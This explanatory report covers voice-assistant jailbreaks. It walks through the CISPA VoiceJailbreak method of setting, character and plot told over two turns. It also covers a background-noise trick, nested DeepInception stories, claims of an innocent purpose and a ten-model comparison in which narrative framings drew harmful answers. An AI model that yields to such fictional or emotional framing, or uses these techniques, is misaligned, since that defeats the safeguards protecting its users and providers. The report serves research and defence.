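# Role-play, storytelling and emotional persuasion spoken to voice assistants

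## How a voice assistant hears a request and decides whether to refuse

A voice assistant is a program that answers spoken requests aloud. Older assistants such as Siri and Alexa mostly handled short commands. Newer ones such as ChatGPT Voice use a large language model and can talk about almost anything. More than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through its voice and dictation features in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The companies that run these assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as instructions for committing a crime. Some users try to get around these refusals by putting the request in a story, giving the assistant a character to play, or pleading with it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse under its safety training or its provider's rules.

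People first developed jailbreaks in typed chat. Speech adds the speaker's tone and pace to the words. Whether a sad voice can make a model more likely to comply than sad words alone depends on which parts of the system receive the sound.

Suppose a bakery chain runs a telephone assistant whose rules forbid giving out the recipe for the house lemon cake. A caller hesitates, then asks for the recipe in an unsteady voice.

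### From microphone to answer

A cascaded system runs three models in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the caller's speech into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI concedes that information could be lost between the models. Any unsteadiness in the caller's voice is lost at the first step, because the transcript holds only the words and perhaps an "um", if the recogniser keeps such sounds. The language model therefore receives roughly what it would have received if the caller had typed the request. If the caller says that a sick relative is longing for a cake, that plea survives because it is in the words.

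A cascade should therefore respond the same way to a tearful request and a flat one if their transcripts match. The speaker's emotion can affect the response only by changing the transcript. Sobbing may garble a word, or a long pause may split the request in two.

In an end-to-end system, one model processes the sound directly, so pitch, loudness and pace are still available when it forms a reply. GPT-4o, for example, uses a single neural network for text, images and audio, and answers speech in 320 milliseconds on average, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, argue that access to vocal cues makes end-to-end models both better at conversation and easier to manipulate, since a change of tone can alter how the model interprets the speaker's intent.

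A model can receive the sound of a request without using it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared end-to-end models with cascades built around the same language model, so that differences in reasoning ability would not be mistaken for differences in how they process audio. The open end-to-end model Ultravox behaved very much like a cascade. When sorting news items by topic, its agreement with its matched cascade reached 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and when both systems were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time.

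That is unsurprising for news, where the words are enough, but emotion is harder. On short clips of television dialogue, the best cascade identified the speaker's emotion 51.8% of the time from the transcript alone. Three open end-to-end models, which also received the audio, scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. The cascade used a different language model from theirs, so part of the gap may be unrelated to processing the audio. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash only tied with the cascade on emotion but did better on sarcasm, scoring 68.1% against 60.0%. Billa also cites *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) for the finding that such models rely on the transcript even when the task is to recognise emotion.

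None of these tasks involved a refusal, so they cannot show whether a tearful voice makes an assistant less likely to refuse. The results still make it unsafe to infer such an effect from the architecture alone, or to assume that a result from one end-to-end model applies to another.

Billa has a quantity that helps to say what a good assistant ought to do with tone. The acoustic surplus of a task is

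I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The surplus is what the sound adds to the words. For the lemon cake it should be zero: the rule forbids giving out the recipe, and a sob does not change the rule. If the bakery's assistant gives way to a sob, it has made a mistake. (Other cases differ. A voice in distress can matter a good deal when a caller talks about self-harm.)

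GPT-Live, the newest design, took over ChatGPT Voice in July 2026. It is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, and it hands harder questions to another model in the background. OpenAI opened it to outside developers on 10 September, as announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The model that hears the user may therefore not be the one that works out the answer, and the user's tone reaches the second model only if the first passes it on. Most published jailbreak tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or small open models, so they cover earlier designs.

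### When the caller has finished

Before GPT-Live, an assistant had to decide when the caller's turn was over before it could reply. The simplest method is to wait for silence. In the example settings in OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, half a second of silence ends the turn. The reference page *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection* lists the same 500 milliseconds as the default and warns that with shorter values the model may start replying during a brief pause. If a caller says "Could you give me", pauses to swallow, and then says "the recipe for the lemon cake", the assistant may already be answering the first half.

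A more elaborate method, which OpenAI calls semantic detection, adds a classifier that estimates from the words whether the speaker is done. If the caller trails off with an "uhhm", the estimate falls and the system waits longer to reply, according to OpenAI's *Server events*. This delay is one of the few direct, documented effects of hesitation on an assistant.

Long prompts are the most likely to be cut off when a voice assistant treats silence as the end of a request. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) played spoken versions of well-known typed jailbreaks to ChatGPT's voice mode, which lasted 171 seconds on average. A recording that long has many pauses between sentences, and in some trials the model began to answer before the recording reached the forbidden question, so the attack counted as a failure even though no safeguard had blocked it.

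Pauses can also distort a comparison of voices. Sighs, sobs and hesitations add silence to a recording, so the assistant may cut off an emotional reading but receive a flat reading of the same words in full. Researchers can avoid this by submitting the complete audio file as a single input instead of playing it aloud to a telephone.

GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening or interrupt, instead of waiting for a turn to end. OpenAI presents this as a fix for the older mode, which tended to mistake a brief pause for the end of a turn. A long story told with natural pauses may therefore reach the new system without being cut off.

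### Where a refusal comes from

Once the full request for the recipe has arrived, the system's defences come into play. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes three: a safeguard on the input, the model's training, and a filter on the output.

Training is the most important of the three because it is the only one built into every copy of the model. After a model has learned to produce language, its developer trains it further to decline certain requests. Most of that training has used text, so it may not carry over to speech. OpenAI checked this for GPT-4o in 2024 by turning its existing text safety tests into synthetic speech. The share of answers that passed as "not unsafe" was 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio. Those results are close, but OpenAI noted that synthetic speech may not represent the intonation, emotional tone, background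 noise and cross-talk of real calls. It also reported anecdotal evidence that poor audio, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour.

An input filter is a separate classifier that looks for forbidden requests. GPT-4o's filter worked on a transcript of what the user had said. An end-to-end model can therefore receive the caller's unsteady voice while its filter receives only the words. A story, however, changes the words. If the caller asks for a scene in which the bakery's founder teaches an apprentice to make "the yellow one", the transcript no longer looks like a request for the recipe.

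Timing limits input filters too. In a cascade, the transcript is produced first, so developers can run policy checks on it before the language model replies. OpenAI's *Voice agents* gives this as a reason to choose that design. In an end-to-end session, the transcript is a by-product and can arrive after the reply has begun. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* recommends treating it as a rough guide to what the user said, since the model may have interpreted the audio differently. Developers who want to check the transcript first can hold back the reply, which adds a delay.

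An output filter checks the assistant's answer. In OpenAI's toolkit for developers, the filter runs on the transcript of the reply, by default after every 100 characters. Software produces text faster than a voice can speak it, so the filter can often stop a bad answer before the caller hears it. The filter does not depend on how the caller asked, because quantities of flour, butter and lemon look the same whether the caller told a story, pleaded or sobbed to get them. However, the answer may be so heavily fictionalised that the filter no longer recognises a recipe.

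OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Live as combining trained refusals with checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation. When a check flags something, the system can steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or end the call. When GPT-Live delegates work to another model, that model's safety training applies.

A refusal sounds much the same to the user whether it comes from the model or another part of the system, but its source matters a great deal when interpreting experiments. Researchers who download an open model and run it alone test only the model's trained behaviour, whereas someone using a phone app is dealing with the whole system. An attack that works on the model alone may therefore fail in the app, and failure in the app does not prove that the model would have refused by itself.

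### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. If the bakery has 50 secret recipes and a story gets the assistant to reveal 10 of them, the rate is 10/50, or 0.20. A system that refuses everything would have a perfect rate of 0 but be useless, so the benign refusal rate measures the share of harmless requests, such as a question about opening hours, that the system refuses.

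The judge is the person, model or rule that decides whether an answer is harmful. In Shen and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled every answer by hand. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a version of which was also among the models under attack, and Feng and colleagues likewise used a language model. The choice of judge needs particular care with stories, because an assistant can play its character without giving usable instructions. If the assistant charmingly plays the founder and tells the apprentice to fold in lemons and a little moonlight, a judge looking only for compliance would count the attack as a success, while one that checks whether anybody could bake the cake would not.

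The number of tries matters as much. Under a best-of-N rule, a request counts as a success if any one of N attempts works. If each attempt had an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)^N

so that a 5% chance per call becomes about 64% over 20 calls. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, but the direction holds. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models and measured a success rate of 0.071 for forbidden requests simply spoken aloud, against 0.458 when they tried several voices per request and counted any success. Some of that rise belongs to the voices and some to the extra tries. The voices also differed in language, accent, age, gender and speed as well as emotion, so the figure says little about emotion by itself. Best-of-N is a reasonable way to describe a persistent attacker. It is a poor way to learn whether a sad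 voice is more persuasive than a calm one, unless the calm voice gets as many tries.

### Four things that can change

A caller who tells a touching story in a breaking voice changes several things about a request at once. The words may contain a fictional frame, which is a story, game or screenplay that the request is supposedly part of. They may also contain an emotional appeal, which presses for compliance through pity, guilt, urgency, anger or affection. The request is also spoken instead of written, which gives it a vocal delivery: pitch, loudness, pace and expressed emotion.

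Yu and colleagues write part of this as a formula, a = g(x, s), in which text-to-speech software g turns a text x and a speaking style s into audio a. Story and appeal both belong to x, and delivery is s. To study delivery, an experimenter keeps x fixed and varies s. The control is neutral audio, the same words read aloud without expressed emotion. (No voice is perfectly neutral, and a synthetic one has its own manner, so the label means only that nobody asked for an emotion.)

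The lemon cake needs five versions.

| Version | Words | Medium | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Plain request | Typed | None |
| B | Request inside a story about the founder | Typed | None |
| C | Request with a plea about a sick relative | Typed | None |
| D | Plain request | Spoken | Neutral |
| E | Plain request | Spoken | Tearful |

A fair test changes one factor at a time. Comparing A with B shows the effect of the story, A with C the effect of the plea, A with D the effect of speech alone, and D with E the effect of the tearful voice. Comparing A with E changes both the medium and the tone of voice, so if E succeeds more often, nobody can tell whether the tears or the switch to audio made the difference. Yu and colleagues' published comparison of typed stories with the same stories spoken in persuasive styles also changes medium and delivery together.

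The rest of the set-up also has to stay the same, including the model version, the judge, the number of tries and the way the audio reaches the system. OpenAI gives developers similar advice for testing voice agents. It suggests starting with synthetic speech, which is easy to repeat exactly, then moving on to recordings of real people and finally to whole conversations. Nearly all the jailbreak experiments belong to the first stage.

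Changing one thing at a time can still miss effects that depend on a combination. A tearful voice might not help a plain request succeed but might help a plea about a sick relative a good deal, because the voice fits the words. Testing this takes two more recordings, one of the plea read neutrally and one of the plea read in tears. If tears raise the success rate more for the plea than for the plain request, the voice and the wording reinforce each other.

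## The 2024 experiment that told short stories to GPT-4o

In May 2024, four researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, told very short stories to ChatGPT's voice mode and got answers to more than three-quarters of their forbidden requests. Shen and colleagues called the method VoiceJailbreak and described their study as the first systematic test of jailbreaks on GPT-4o's voice mode. They compared questions spoken plainly with the same questions spoken inside a story, always in a calm synthetic voice. The stories clearly helped, though by less than the three-quarters figure suggests. The app almost certainly gave its language model only a transcript, so the study tested the effect of spoken wording and not of tone.

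### A laptop talking to a phone

Outside researchers could reach the voice mode only through the ChatGPT app, so the team ran the tests by hand. They converted each request to speech with tts-1, OpenAI's text-to-speech model. They then played the recording from a MacBook about 10 centimetres from a phone running the app with a paid ChatGPT Plus account. They kept the volume constant and the room quiet, and used two sets of equipment with separate accounts in case one account behaved oddly. The tests took ten days, and the team noticed no update to the model during that time.

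They held about 1,000 conversations in all. The published rates cover a little over 500 of them, and the rest may be trial runs or repeats on the second account.

Shen and colleagues drew 30 forbidden questions at random from an existing collection, five for each of six categories that OpenAI's usage policy ruled out (illegal activity, hate speech, physical harm, fraud, pornography and violations of privacy). The questions vary widely in seriousness. One concerns chemical weapons, while others ask how to remove a watermark from a copyrighted image or for the names of adult performers. A success in this study means that the assistant broke the policy, even if its answer could do little harm.

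Two of the authors judged the responses only on whether each one answered the question, and discussed the doubtful cases. One of the published successes, a plan for a bank robbery, reads much like the outline of a heist film, and a stricter judge might have rejected it. The researchers thought that answers given inside a story were more detailed and easier to act on than answers to direct questions, but they supported this with examples rather than measurements.

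### Setting, character and plot

VoiceJailbreak takes three elements from guides to writing fiction. The setting is an invented situation and a reassurance that nothing in it is real or harmful. The character is the role the assistant plays. The plot is the forbidden question, reworded as an instruction.

Shen and colleagues wrote three stories on this pattern. The assistant played a hacker in a game, a detailed guide in a science-fiction screenplay, and a magic mirror in an imaginary world. The researchers used the same three stories for all 30 questions, changing only the plot.

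They told each story in two turns. The first turn introduced the setting and character, and contained nothing forbidden. In the published examples, the assistant cheerfully accepted the part and asked what the mission was. The second turn gave the plot. If the bakery's caller worked this way, she would first propose a play and cast the assistant as the founder, wait for it to agree, and then tell the founder to teach her apprentice to make the lemon cake.

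The stories averaged 25 words and took eight seconds to say. For comparison, the researchers recorded five typed jailbreaks that had worked best against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in an earlier study. These averaged 422 words and 171 seconds. The stories were also simpler, scoring 5.3 on the Coleman-Liau index, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs, compared with 12.4 for the typed jailbreaks. A person could easily memorise one of the stories and say it aloud, but would find that hard with a jailbreak lasting nearly three minutes.

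Turning a question into a plot usually meant little more than dropping "can you" from the front, but in a few cases it changed the request, which matters for the results. The tax evasion plot included an innocent purpose, recognising people who evade tax. One hate speech question was about methods of promoting violence against a political group, while the plot was about what kind of scenario could promote it.

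### From rates to counts

The study used 30 questions, so its success rates correspond to small counts. Three stories make 90 conversations, and five typed jailbreaks make 150. The stories succeeded in 70 of 90 conversations, direct questions in 7 of 30, and the spoken versions of typed jailbreaks in 5 of 150.

Numbers this small leave a good deal of room for chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit a count reasonably well. Wilson's formula is a common choice for small samples:

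(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of conversations, and z is 1.96. For direct questions, p is 7/30, and the formula gives 0.264 ± 0.146, or roughly 12% to 41%.

| What the assistant heard (in English) | Rate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 0.233 | 7 of 30 | 12% to 41% |
| Typed jailbreaks read aloud | 0.033 | 5 of 150 | 1% to 8% |
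| All three stories, two turns | 0.778 | 70 of 90 | 68% to 85% |
| Game story, two turns | 0.733 | 22 of 30 | 56% to 86% |
| Game story, one turn | 0.600 | 18 of 30 | 42% to 75% |
| Game story without the reassurance | 0.533 | 16 of 30 | 36% to 70% |
| Game story without the character | 0.467 | 14 of 30 | 30% to 64% |
| Plot alone | 0.300 | 9 of 30 | 17% to 48% |

The formula treats every conversation as independent, which makes the intervals too narrow where the researchers used the same questions several times. If the assistant refuses a question in one story, it is probably more likely to refuse it in the others. If each question always had the same result in all three stories, the 90 conversations would provide only as much information as 30, and the interval for stories would widen to about 60% to 89%, still far from the interval for direct questions. The intervals also account only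 for chance, not for the choice of judge or how well these questions represent what people ask.

The three stories succeeded almost equally often, 22 times for the game and 24 times each for the screenplay and the magic mirror. These results give no evidence that one kind of fiction works better than another.

### The weaker baseline

Shen and colleagues highlight a rise in success rate from 0.033 to 0.778, a factor of 23. The lower figure is for typed jailbreaks read aloud. Asking the question without a jailbreak succeeded seven times as often.

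The reason seems to be that OpenAI's defences already recognised those prompts. GPT-4o gave most of them the same short refusal, even when the researchers replaced the forbidden question with a harmless sum, one plus one. It was presumably reacting to the wording around the question.

Speech probably didn't cause the old jailbreaks to fail, except where the app cut off a recording during a pause. In *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) typed harmful requests to GPT-4o in six well-known jailbreak templates and recorded a success rate of 0.0%, again lower than for the same requests with no template. They too suspected that OpenAI was matching known patterns. The old jailbreaks had stopped working in both text and speech, so comparing the stories with them shows how dated those prompts were more than how strong the stories were.

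Direct questions are the fairer baseline, because someone who wants a forbidden answer can always just ask for it. Against that baseline, the increase is from 0.233 to 0.778, a factor of a little over three. The effect is large, and the intervals support it.

The study also tested the plot without any setting or character, which gives an even closer comparison because this version uses the reworded instruction but leaves out the fiction. The category results, converted to counts out of five, show where the story made a difference.

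| Category | Direct question | Plot alone | Game story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical harm | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fraud | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pornography | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **7** | **9** | **22** |

For hate speech, the rewording accounted for the whole increase. Two of the five questions succeeded when asked directly and four succeeded as bare instructions, and adding the game left the total at four. That fits the softened wording of the plots in that category. For pornography, neither the rewording nor the game helped, and the game story got as many answers as a plain question. The game's entire advantage over its own plot, 13 questions out of 30, comes from illegal activity, physical harm, fraud and privacy.

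Even there, the story did not always work. In one failed attempt, which the researchers print in full, the assistant joined the game but refused as soon as it heard the question about a chemical weapon. The refusal shows that accepting a role did not commit the assistant to everything that followed. Five questions per category are too few to rank the categories by how well the assistant resisted.

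### Taking the story apart

The removal tests used only the game story. Successes fell from 22 to 16 without the reassurance that this was a simulation and nothing bad was going on, to 14 with the reassurance but no character, and to 9 with neither setting nor character. Shen and colleagues conclude that all three elements are indispensable.

"Indispensable" is too strong, since each incomplete version still beat the bare plot, but the falls are probably not all luck. Each version faced the same 30 questions, so the test is how many questions switched between answered and refused. The study reports totals by category, not the outcome of each question, so we can calculate only a best case. In that case, removing the reassurance moved six questions from answered to refused and none the other way. If the reassurance had no effect, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 32 comparisons.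 For the character, the best case is eight questions moving to refused, and the figure is once in 128. Any switches from refused to answered would weaken both results.

The reassurance is a claim about the speaker's intentions more than part of a story, and a caller could attach it to a request with no game, screenplay or mirror in it. The study did not test this, so it cannot separate the effect of the caller's promise of good behaviour from that of the fiction around it. Up to six of the 13 extra successes may be partly due to that promise.

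The evidence that two turns work better than one is weaker than that from the removal tests. When the researchers delivered the whole game story in a single turn, 18 questions succeeded, compared with 22 over two turns. Success fell in fraud, pornography and privacy and was unchanged in the other categories. Four questions would all change in the same direction by chance about one time in eight, so two turns may well be better, but this test cannot establish it.

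If the difference is real, it has at least two possible explanations. One is that the assistant has already accepted the part by the end of the first turn, and a language model tends to continue in the same way. The other is that a single recording of both the set-up and the request has a pause in the middle, where an app that listens for silence might interrupt. A two-turn conversation that opened with small talk instead of a story would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

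In Chinese, the game story succeeded on 22 of 30 questions, the same total as in English, while direct questions succeeded on 9. Compared with English, successes rose to five out of five for hate speech and fell to three out of five for illegal activity. The effect does not seem to depend on English phrasing. However, the researchers chose Chinese because models have plenty of training data in it, so the result cannot be extended to languages with little safety training.

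### One question in five

Shen and colleagues also tried three common fiction techniques as refinements. One changed the point of view, presenting the forbidden act as something a third person had done. Another added a red herring, giving the request a respectable purpose such as exposing a scam. They report one successful conversation for each of these two, but no success rates. The red herring was not entirely new, because the tax evasion plot in the main experiment already had one.

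Foreshadowing is the only refinement with a reported success rate. The caller asks a milder, related question first and then moves on to the forbidden one. This raised the success rate for pornography from 0.400 to 0.600, but the category has only five questions, so successes went from two to three. The 95% intervals, 12% to 77% and 23% to 88%, mostly overlap.

The evidence for foreshadowing is further weakened by the magic mirror story having already scored three out of five on pornography without it. The "milder" question in the published example is also one of the five forbidden questions in that category, so the assistant was supposed to refuse the warm-up too. Foreshadowing may still work, since leading up to a request gradually is an old method of persuasion, but a single extra answer is very weak evidence that it does.

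### Which voice mode was in the app

The study's title names GPT-4o, and the introduction describes the model as end-to-end. That description fits the system OpenAI demonstrated on 13 May 2024, but not the one customers could use that month.

ChatGPT had offered voice conversations to Plus subscribers since 25 September 2023 and to free users since 21 November that year, using the original cascade. When OpenAI announced the new model in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), it limited the public release to text and image inputs and text outputs, and promised some Plus subscribers an early version of the new Voice Mode "in the coming weeks". The 13 May entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) also lists only the text and image capabilities as released.

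The confusion was easy to fall into because the app showed "4o" at the top of the screen and had a headphone button at the bottom that started a spoken conversation. In *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) warned on 15 May that this was misleading a lot of people. He wrote that the app was still running the cascade, which used a separate model, Whisper, to recognise speech. The next day OpenAI added a notice to the iPhone app, telling people who pressed the button that a new Voice Mode was coming soon.

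On 25 June, 9to5Google (2024) reported that OpenAI had delayed the small first release of its new voice mode by at least a month. VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT Voice Mode* quoted OpenAI as saying this was partly to improve the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". The new system, by then called Advanced Voice Mode, reached a small group of Plus subscribers on 30 July. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced by ForkLog (2024), promised that the mode "senses and responds to your emotions".

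General release to Plus and Team subscribers began on 24 September, though ASCII.jp (2024) noted that it was not yet available in the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other European countries. The web version followed on 19 November. OpenAI updated the successor, GPT-Live, to version 1.1 on 15 October 2026.

Shen and colleagues posted their paper on 29 May 2024, two months before the first ordinary subscriber received Advanced Voice. They used the official app with a normal Plus account and mention no special access, so they were almost certainly talking to the old cascade. The Decoder's *Creative stories can jailbreak ChatGPT voice, study finds* raised the same doubt and added that nobody outside OpenAI could be sure whether GPT-4o was even writing the replies. Willison's account suggests that it was. If so, the study did test GPT-4o, but only on text transcribed from speech.

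On a cascade, a rate of 0.778 is evidence about the effect of a fictional frame in spoken wording. It gives no reason to think that GPT-4o's hearing made it easier to fool. The assistant's humanlike way of conversing inspired the researchers, but the app did not yet let the model hear speech directly.

The researchers asked the 30 direct questions in three synthetic voices, Fable (which they treated as neutral), Nova (which OpenAI identifies as female) and Onyx (which it identifies as male). The scores were identical in every category, which is consistent with a cascade in which all three readings produced the same transcript.

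The matching scores alone would prove little, because an end-to-end model could also ignore the sex of a voice when deciding whether to refuse, and five questions per category are too few to reveal small differences. The argument rests on the release dates, and the scores are only consistent with it. All three voices were also calm, with none pleading or in tears, so the scores could not have shown whether emotion matters, even on an end-to-end system.

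The researchers did not also type their stories into ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether speaking them made them more or less effective. Ying and colleagues did compare typed and spoken requests in June 2024, but they played their recordings to the same mobile app, also before Advanced Voice was publicly available, so the same doubt about the system applies to their spoken results.

### Repeating it on a model that hears

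Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 30-question test on Advanced Voice Mode or on GPT-Live. Promptfoo's catalogue entry on the attack, *Voice-Based GPT-4 Jailbreak*, lists independent reproduction as "not documented".

The closest thing to such an experiment is a short trial by SplxAI, a security company, described in *OpenAI's Voice Model Preview* (December 2024). SplxAI tried the CISPA stories on gpt-4o-audio-preview, a version of GPT-4o for developers that accepted audio directly. It converted the stories to speech with tts-1, as the original study had, though it used a different voice, Alloy. The stories alone failed, but when the testers added background noise, such as car horns or airport sounds, the model produced a plan for a bank robbery on the first attempt.

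The trial is too limited to show that the stories worked on the cascade and stopped working once the model processed audio directly. SplxAI does not report how many questions it asked, how many attempts failed, or who or what judged the responses, and it describes no run that combined the noise with a plain request. The stories may have failed because the model was a later version, because SplxAI reached it through a developer interface instead of the app, or because OpenAI had spent part of the summer working on refusals. The success with noise is just as hard to interpret, because a second round of attempts might have worked without any car horns.

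SplxAI also asserts that GPT-4 usually catches such stories and that they get past its safeguards because they are delivered as audio. The CISPA study cannot support that because it included no typed stories. If the release dates are right, the stories in May 2024 got past the safeguards of a model that was reading text.

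## Why a fictional frame weakens refusals

The CISPA stories succeeded against a model that almost certainly received a transcript, so their wording should explain why they worked. Three causes are plausible. Playing a character may conflict with refusing, safety training may cover plain requests better than requests embedded in a story, and a story may make an innocent purpose seem more likely. These causes overlap, and none has been confirmed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons safeguards fail under particular jailbreaks as still poorly understood.

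### Staying in character

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) set out the usual version of the idea that a model's training aims compete. Developers train a language model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These aims mostly agree, but a jailbreak can make them conflict. Telling the bakery's assistant to play the founder is a harmless instruction, and training discourages a model from refusing harmless instructions. Once the founder has started talking to her apprentice, the most likely continuation is more teaching, because characters in stories rarely stop to cite company policy.

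Wei and colleagues' example was DAN, a widely shared typed jailbreak that gave dense instructions for playing a character of that name and asked for answers that began with the name. Their own experiments were simpler and had no story. They told GPT-4 to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement, and it went on to give harmful information. When they changed the phrase to "Hello!", it stopped doing so. An extra instruction was not enough by itself, because the opening had to be one that a refusal would rarely follow.

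*Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to write prompts that steered GPT-4 into personalities willing to comply. The rate of harmful completions rose from 0.23% to 42.5%. That increase comes from the whole automated method, so it does not show how much a character adds to a well-written prompt.

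A more recent test found little benefit from a persona. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, with combinations of three devices: a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert role for the model, and an instruction to score its own confidence. The table and the confidence score together succeeded in five of seven categories of harm, and adding the expert role left the total at five. With only seven categories, the test could easily miss a modest effect, and an expert giving advice is a less developed character than a hacker in a game.

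### Requests that training did not cover

Wei and colleagues also proposed that safety training is narrower than the rest of a model's training. A model learns from an enormous range of text but is trained to refuse on a much smaller set of requests, so it may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it in that form. Their clearest example was Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 could answer harmful requests in Base64 that it refused in English.

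Attacks built on the two ideas got GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 to give on-topic answers to all 32 requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, whatever its quality.

A nested story moves a request further from its plain form. In DeepInception, a method Xuan Li and colleagues published in 2023, characters tell stories within stories, and authority figures in the inner layers give the instructions. A bakery version might have the founder tell a story in which her teacher explains the cake to a pupil. Yu and colleagues typed DeepInception prompts into three newer models, using three collections of harmful requests. The success rates were 40% to 44% for GPT-4o Realtime, 73% to 86% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 77% to 99% for the open model Qwen2.5-Omni.

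Yu and colleagues' results do not include plain typed requests, but *MUSE* provides a rough baseline. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) typed 200 harmful requests directly to Qwen2.5-Omni and got full compliance 0.5% of the time. The two studies used different judges, and Yu and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o, is more lenient. On one set of 190 responses, GPT-4o labelled 12.1% as full compliance, while Wang and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.2, labelled 4.7%. A difference of that size could inflate the DeepInception figures, but it is too small to explain the gap between 0.5% and 77%.

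If fictional frames work because safety training doesn't cover them, a jailbreak should weaken once developers train against it. The old typed prompts in the CISPA study had indeed stopped working. Shida and colleagues see further support in their own result: the contrast table succeeded in one category on its own and in five when they added the confidence score. A model might have learned to handle each technique separately but not the two together. They also suggest that the extra task overloads the model's safety reasoning, but they measured success rates rather than load.

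### A more innocent purpose

A story can also make a refusal look like a mistake. Suppose 100 callers ask the bakery's assistant for a scene set in its kitchen, and 95 of them want a scene while five want the recipe. An assistant trained to be useful to the 95 will tend to accept the request, which also helps the other five. Those five can easily copy an honest caller's wording. If more people seeking the recipe do this, the wording becomes weaker evidence of innocence, but the assistant will not adjust until its developer retrains it.

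Shen and colleagues relied on this when they built a reassurance into their stories, and the game story succeeded less often without it.

Claiming an innocent purpose can be enough to get a harmful answer from a 2026 model, even without any fiction. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a test of long conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harmful answer in two of five conversations, both times on the first turn. One request was presented as graduate research and the other as a test of a computer network. Gemini 3.1 Pro also complied with the research version. Five conversations per model are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

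A respectable reason for producing harmful text, such as fiction, does not always overcome a refusal. The contrast table in Shida and colleagues' test offered another such reason by presenting the text as a bad example for teaching, but used alone it succeeded in only one of seven categories.

### Ten models, one hundred requests

The best spoken evidence comes from Feng and colleagues' comparison of ten open audio-language models in May 2026, which put the same requests into several kinds of wording. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and had a language model rewrite each one in three ways:

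- A literal jailbreak demanded compliance, for example by telling the model to ignore its rules or not to refuse. It contained no role or story.
- A diluted version placed the request, still explicit, among unrelated harmless tasks.
- A narrative version gave the assistant a role in an imagined situation and told it to carry out the request in character.

Text-to-speech software read the originals and the rewritten versions at normal speed in the same neutral, middle-aged male voice. The models received only the audio and responded to each recording once. The table gives the attack success rates with no added defence.

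| Model | Direct speech | Literal jailbreak | Diluted request | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| MiDashengLM-7B | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
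| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| **Average** | **0.071** | **0.176** | **0.165** | **0.376** |

Stories drew harmful answers most often on nine of the ten models. Length cannot explain their lead over the other two rewritten versions, because all three averaged between 23 and 26 seconds, compared with six seconds for the plain requests. The most striking case is Qwen3-Omni, which gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests but to 45 of them when they came with a role to play.

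The two Voxtral models account for much of the success of literal jailbreaks. Without them, literal jailbreaks average 0.070, barely above the 0.058 for direct speech, while diluted requests average 0.101 and stories 0.269. On those eight models, instructions that compete openly with refusal added almost nothing, and unusual surroundings added a little. Stories must contribute something else, perhaps the character or the innocent purpose. Or developers may have already trained their models against open demands to break the rules and done less about stories, which would fit the coverage explanation.

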